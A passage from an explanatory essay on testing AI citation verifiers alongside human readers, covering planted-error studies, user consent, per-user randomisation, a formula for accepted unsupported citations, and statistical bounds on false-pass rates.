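Logs from a real product don't show which citations are unsupported. Experts could check a random sample of citations from both groups, but they would find few false passes that users had considered. Planting errors gives researchers more of these cases. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes controlled studies with planted errors that track people's checking and compare how often they rely on AI output with how often it is correct. It also recommends following people for days or weeks when the consequences of advice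 take that long to appear.

The planted errors need to resemble the ones a verifier misses. A link to a page about a different subject is too easy to spot. The best source is a collection of false passes that experts have already found. Asking an AI to invent errors may fail. The model that Peh and colleagues used refused to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, so they use a separate program to insert errors into its drafts.

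Planting a false tick in real work could cause harm. Users should agree beforehand to occasional tests, and the system should reveal and remove each planted error before the work reaches a client, patient or court. Telling people about the tests will make them more careful, but the comparison between groups remains fair if both get the same notice. Immediate feedback on each error would also teach users about the verifier in a way that ordinary use doesn't, so it is better to reveal errors at the end of a session when waiting is safe. In settings where no delay is safe, such as emergency medicine, a simulation is the only acceptable test.

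Researchers should assign each user to one version of the interface rather than assigning each answer separately. Otherwise a false tick on one answer could affect how the same person treats the next one. Biswas and Lin found that checking and disputing were concentrated in some conversations, so thousands of answers from a few hundred users provide much less evidence than the same number of independent answers would.

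### Testing the verifier and the reader together

A developer can't work out the effect of a better verifier from its error rates alone, because readers may respond to the change. The share of unsupported citations that readers end up accepting is

a × P + (1 − a) × Q,

where a is the false-pass rate, P is the share of false passes that readers accept, and Q is the share of correctly flagged citations that they accept anyway. Suppose a is 36%, P is 95% and Q is 15%. Readers then accept 44% of unsupported citations. An update lowers the false-pass rate to 20% but adds many false flags, and readers start to ignore warnings, so Q rises to 35%. They now accept 47%. The verifier catches more bad citations than before, but the interface lets more of them through.

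Tests should report results for the verifier alone, readers alone and the two together. They should count false passes separately from false flags, and give separate results for invented sources, wrong figures and real sources that don't support the claim. A single average could improve because the verifier catches more invented sources, even if readers accept more of the subtle errors.

Readers differ as well. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven simulated the AI. Results from such studies may not apply to lawyers or scientists. How much people checked before they saw any badge may matter more than their expertise, because it determines whether badges raise or lower the number of errors they catch. Researchers could measure this in a first session without badges and report results separately for people who opened no links, some links or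 nearly all of them.

Even a small change to the product can make any of these results outdated. When Peh and colleagues added six facts to the materials for one task, the AI left in a particular fault four times in ten, down from nine in ten.

A company could rerun the verifier on a fixed set of citations after every change, with some new ones each time so that developers don't tune it to the test. The set has to be large. If a verifier makes no false passes on n unsupported citations, its true false-pass rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

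1 − 0.05^(1/n).

That is 45% after 5 citations, 5% after about 59, and 1% after about 300. A new study with readers is more expensive, and a small update may not justify one. It would be needed if the badges looked different or if readers found flags to be wrong more or less often, because either change could alter how readers use every other badge on the page.
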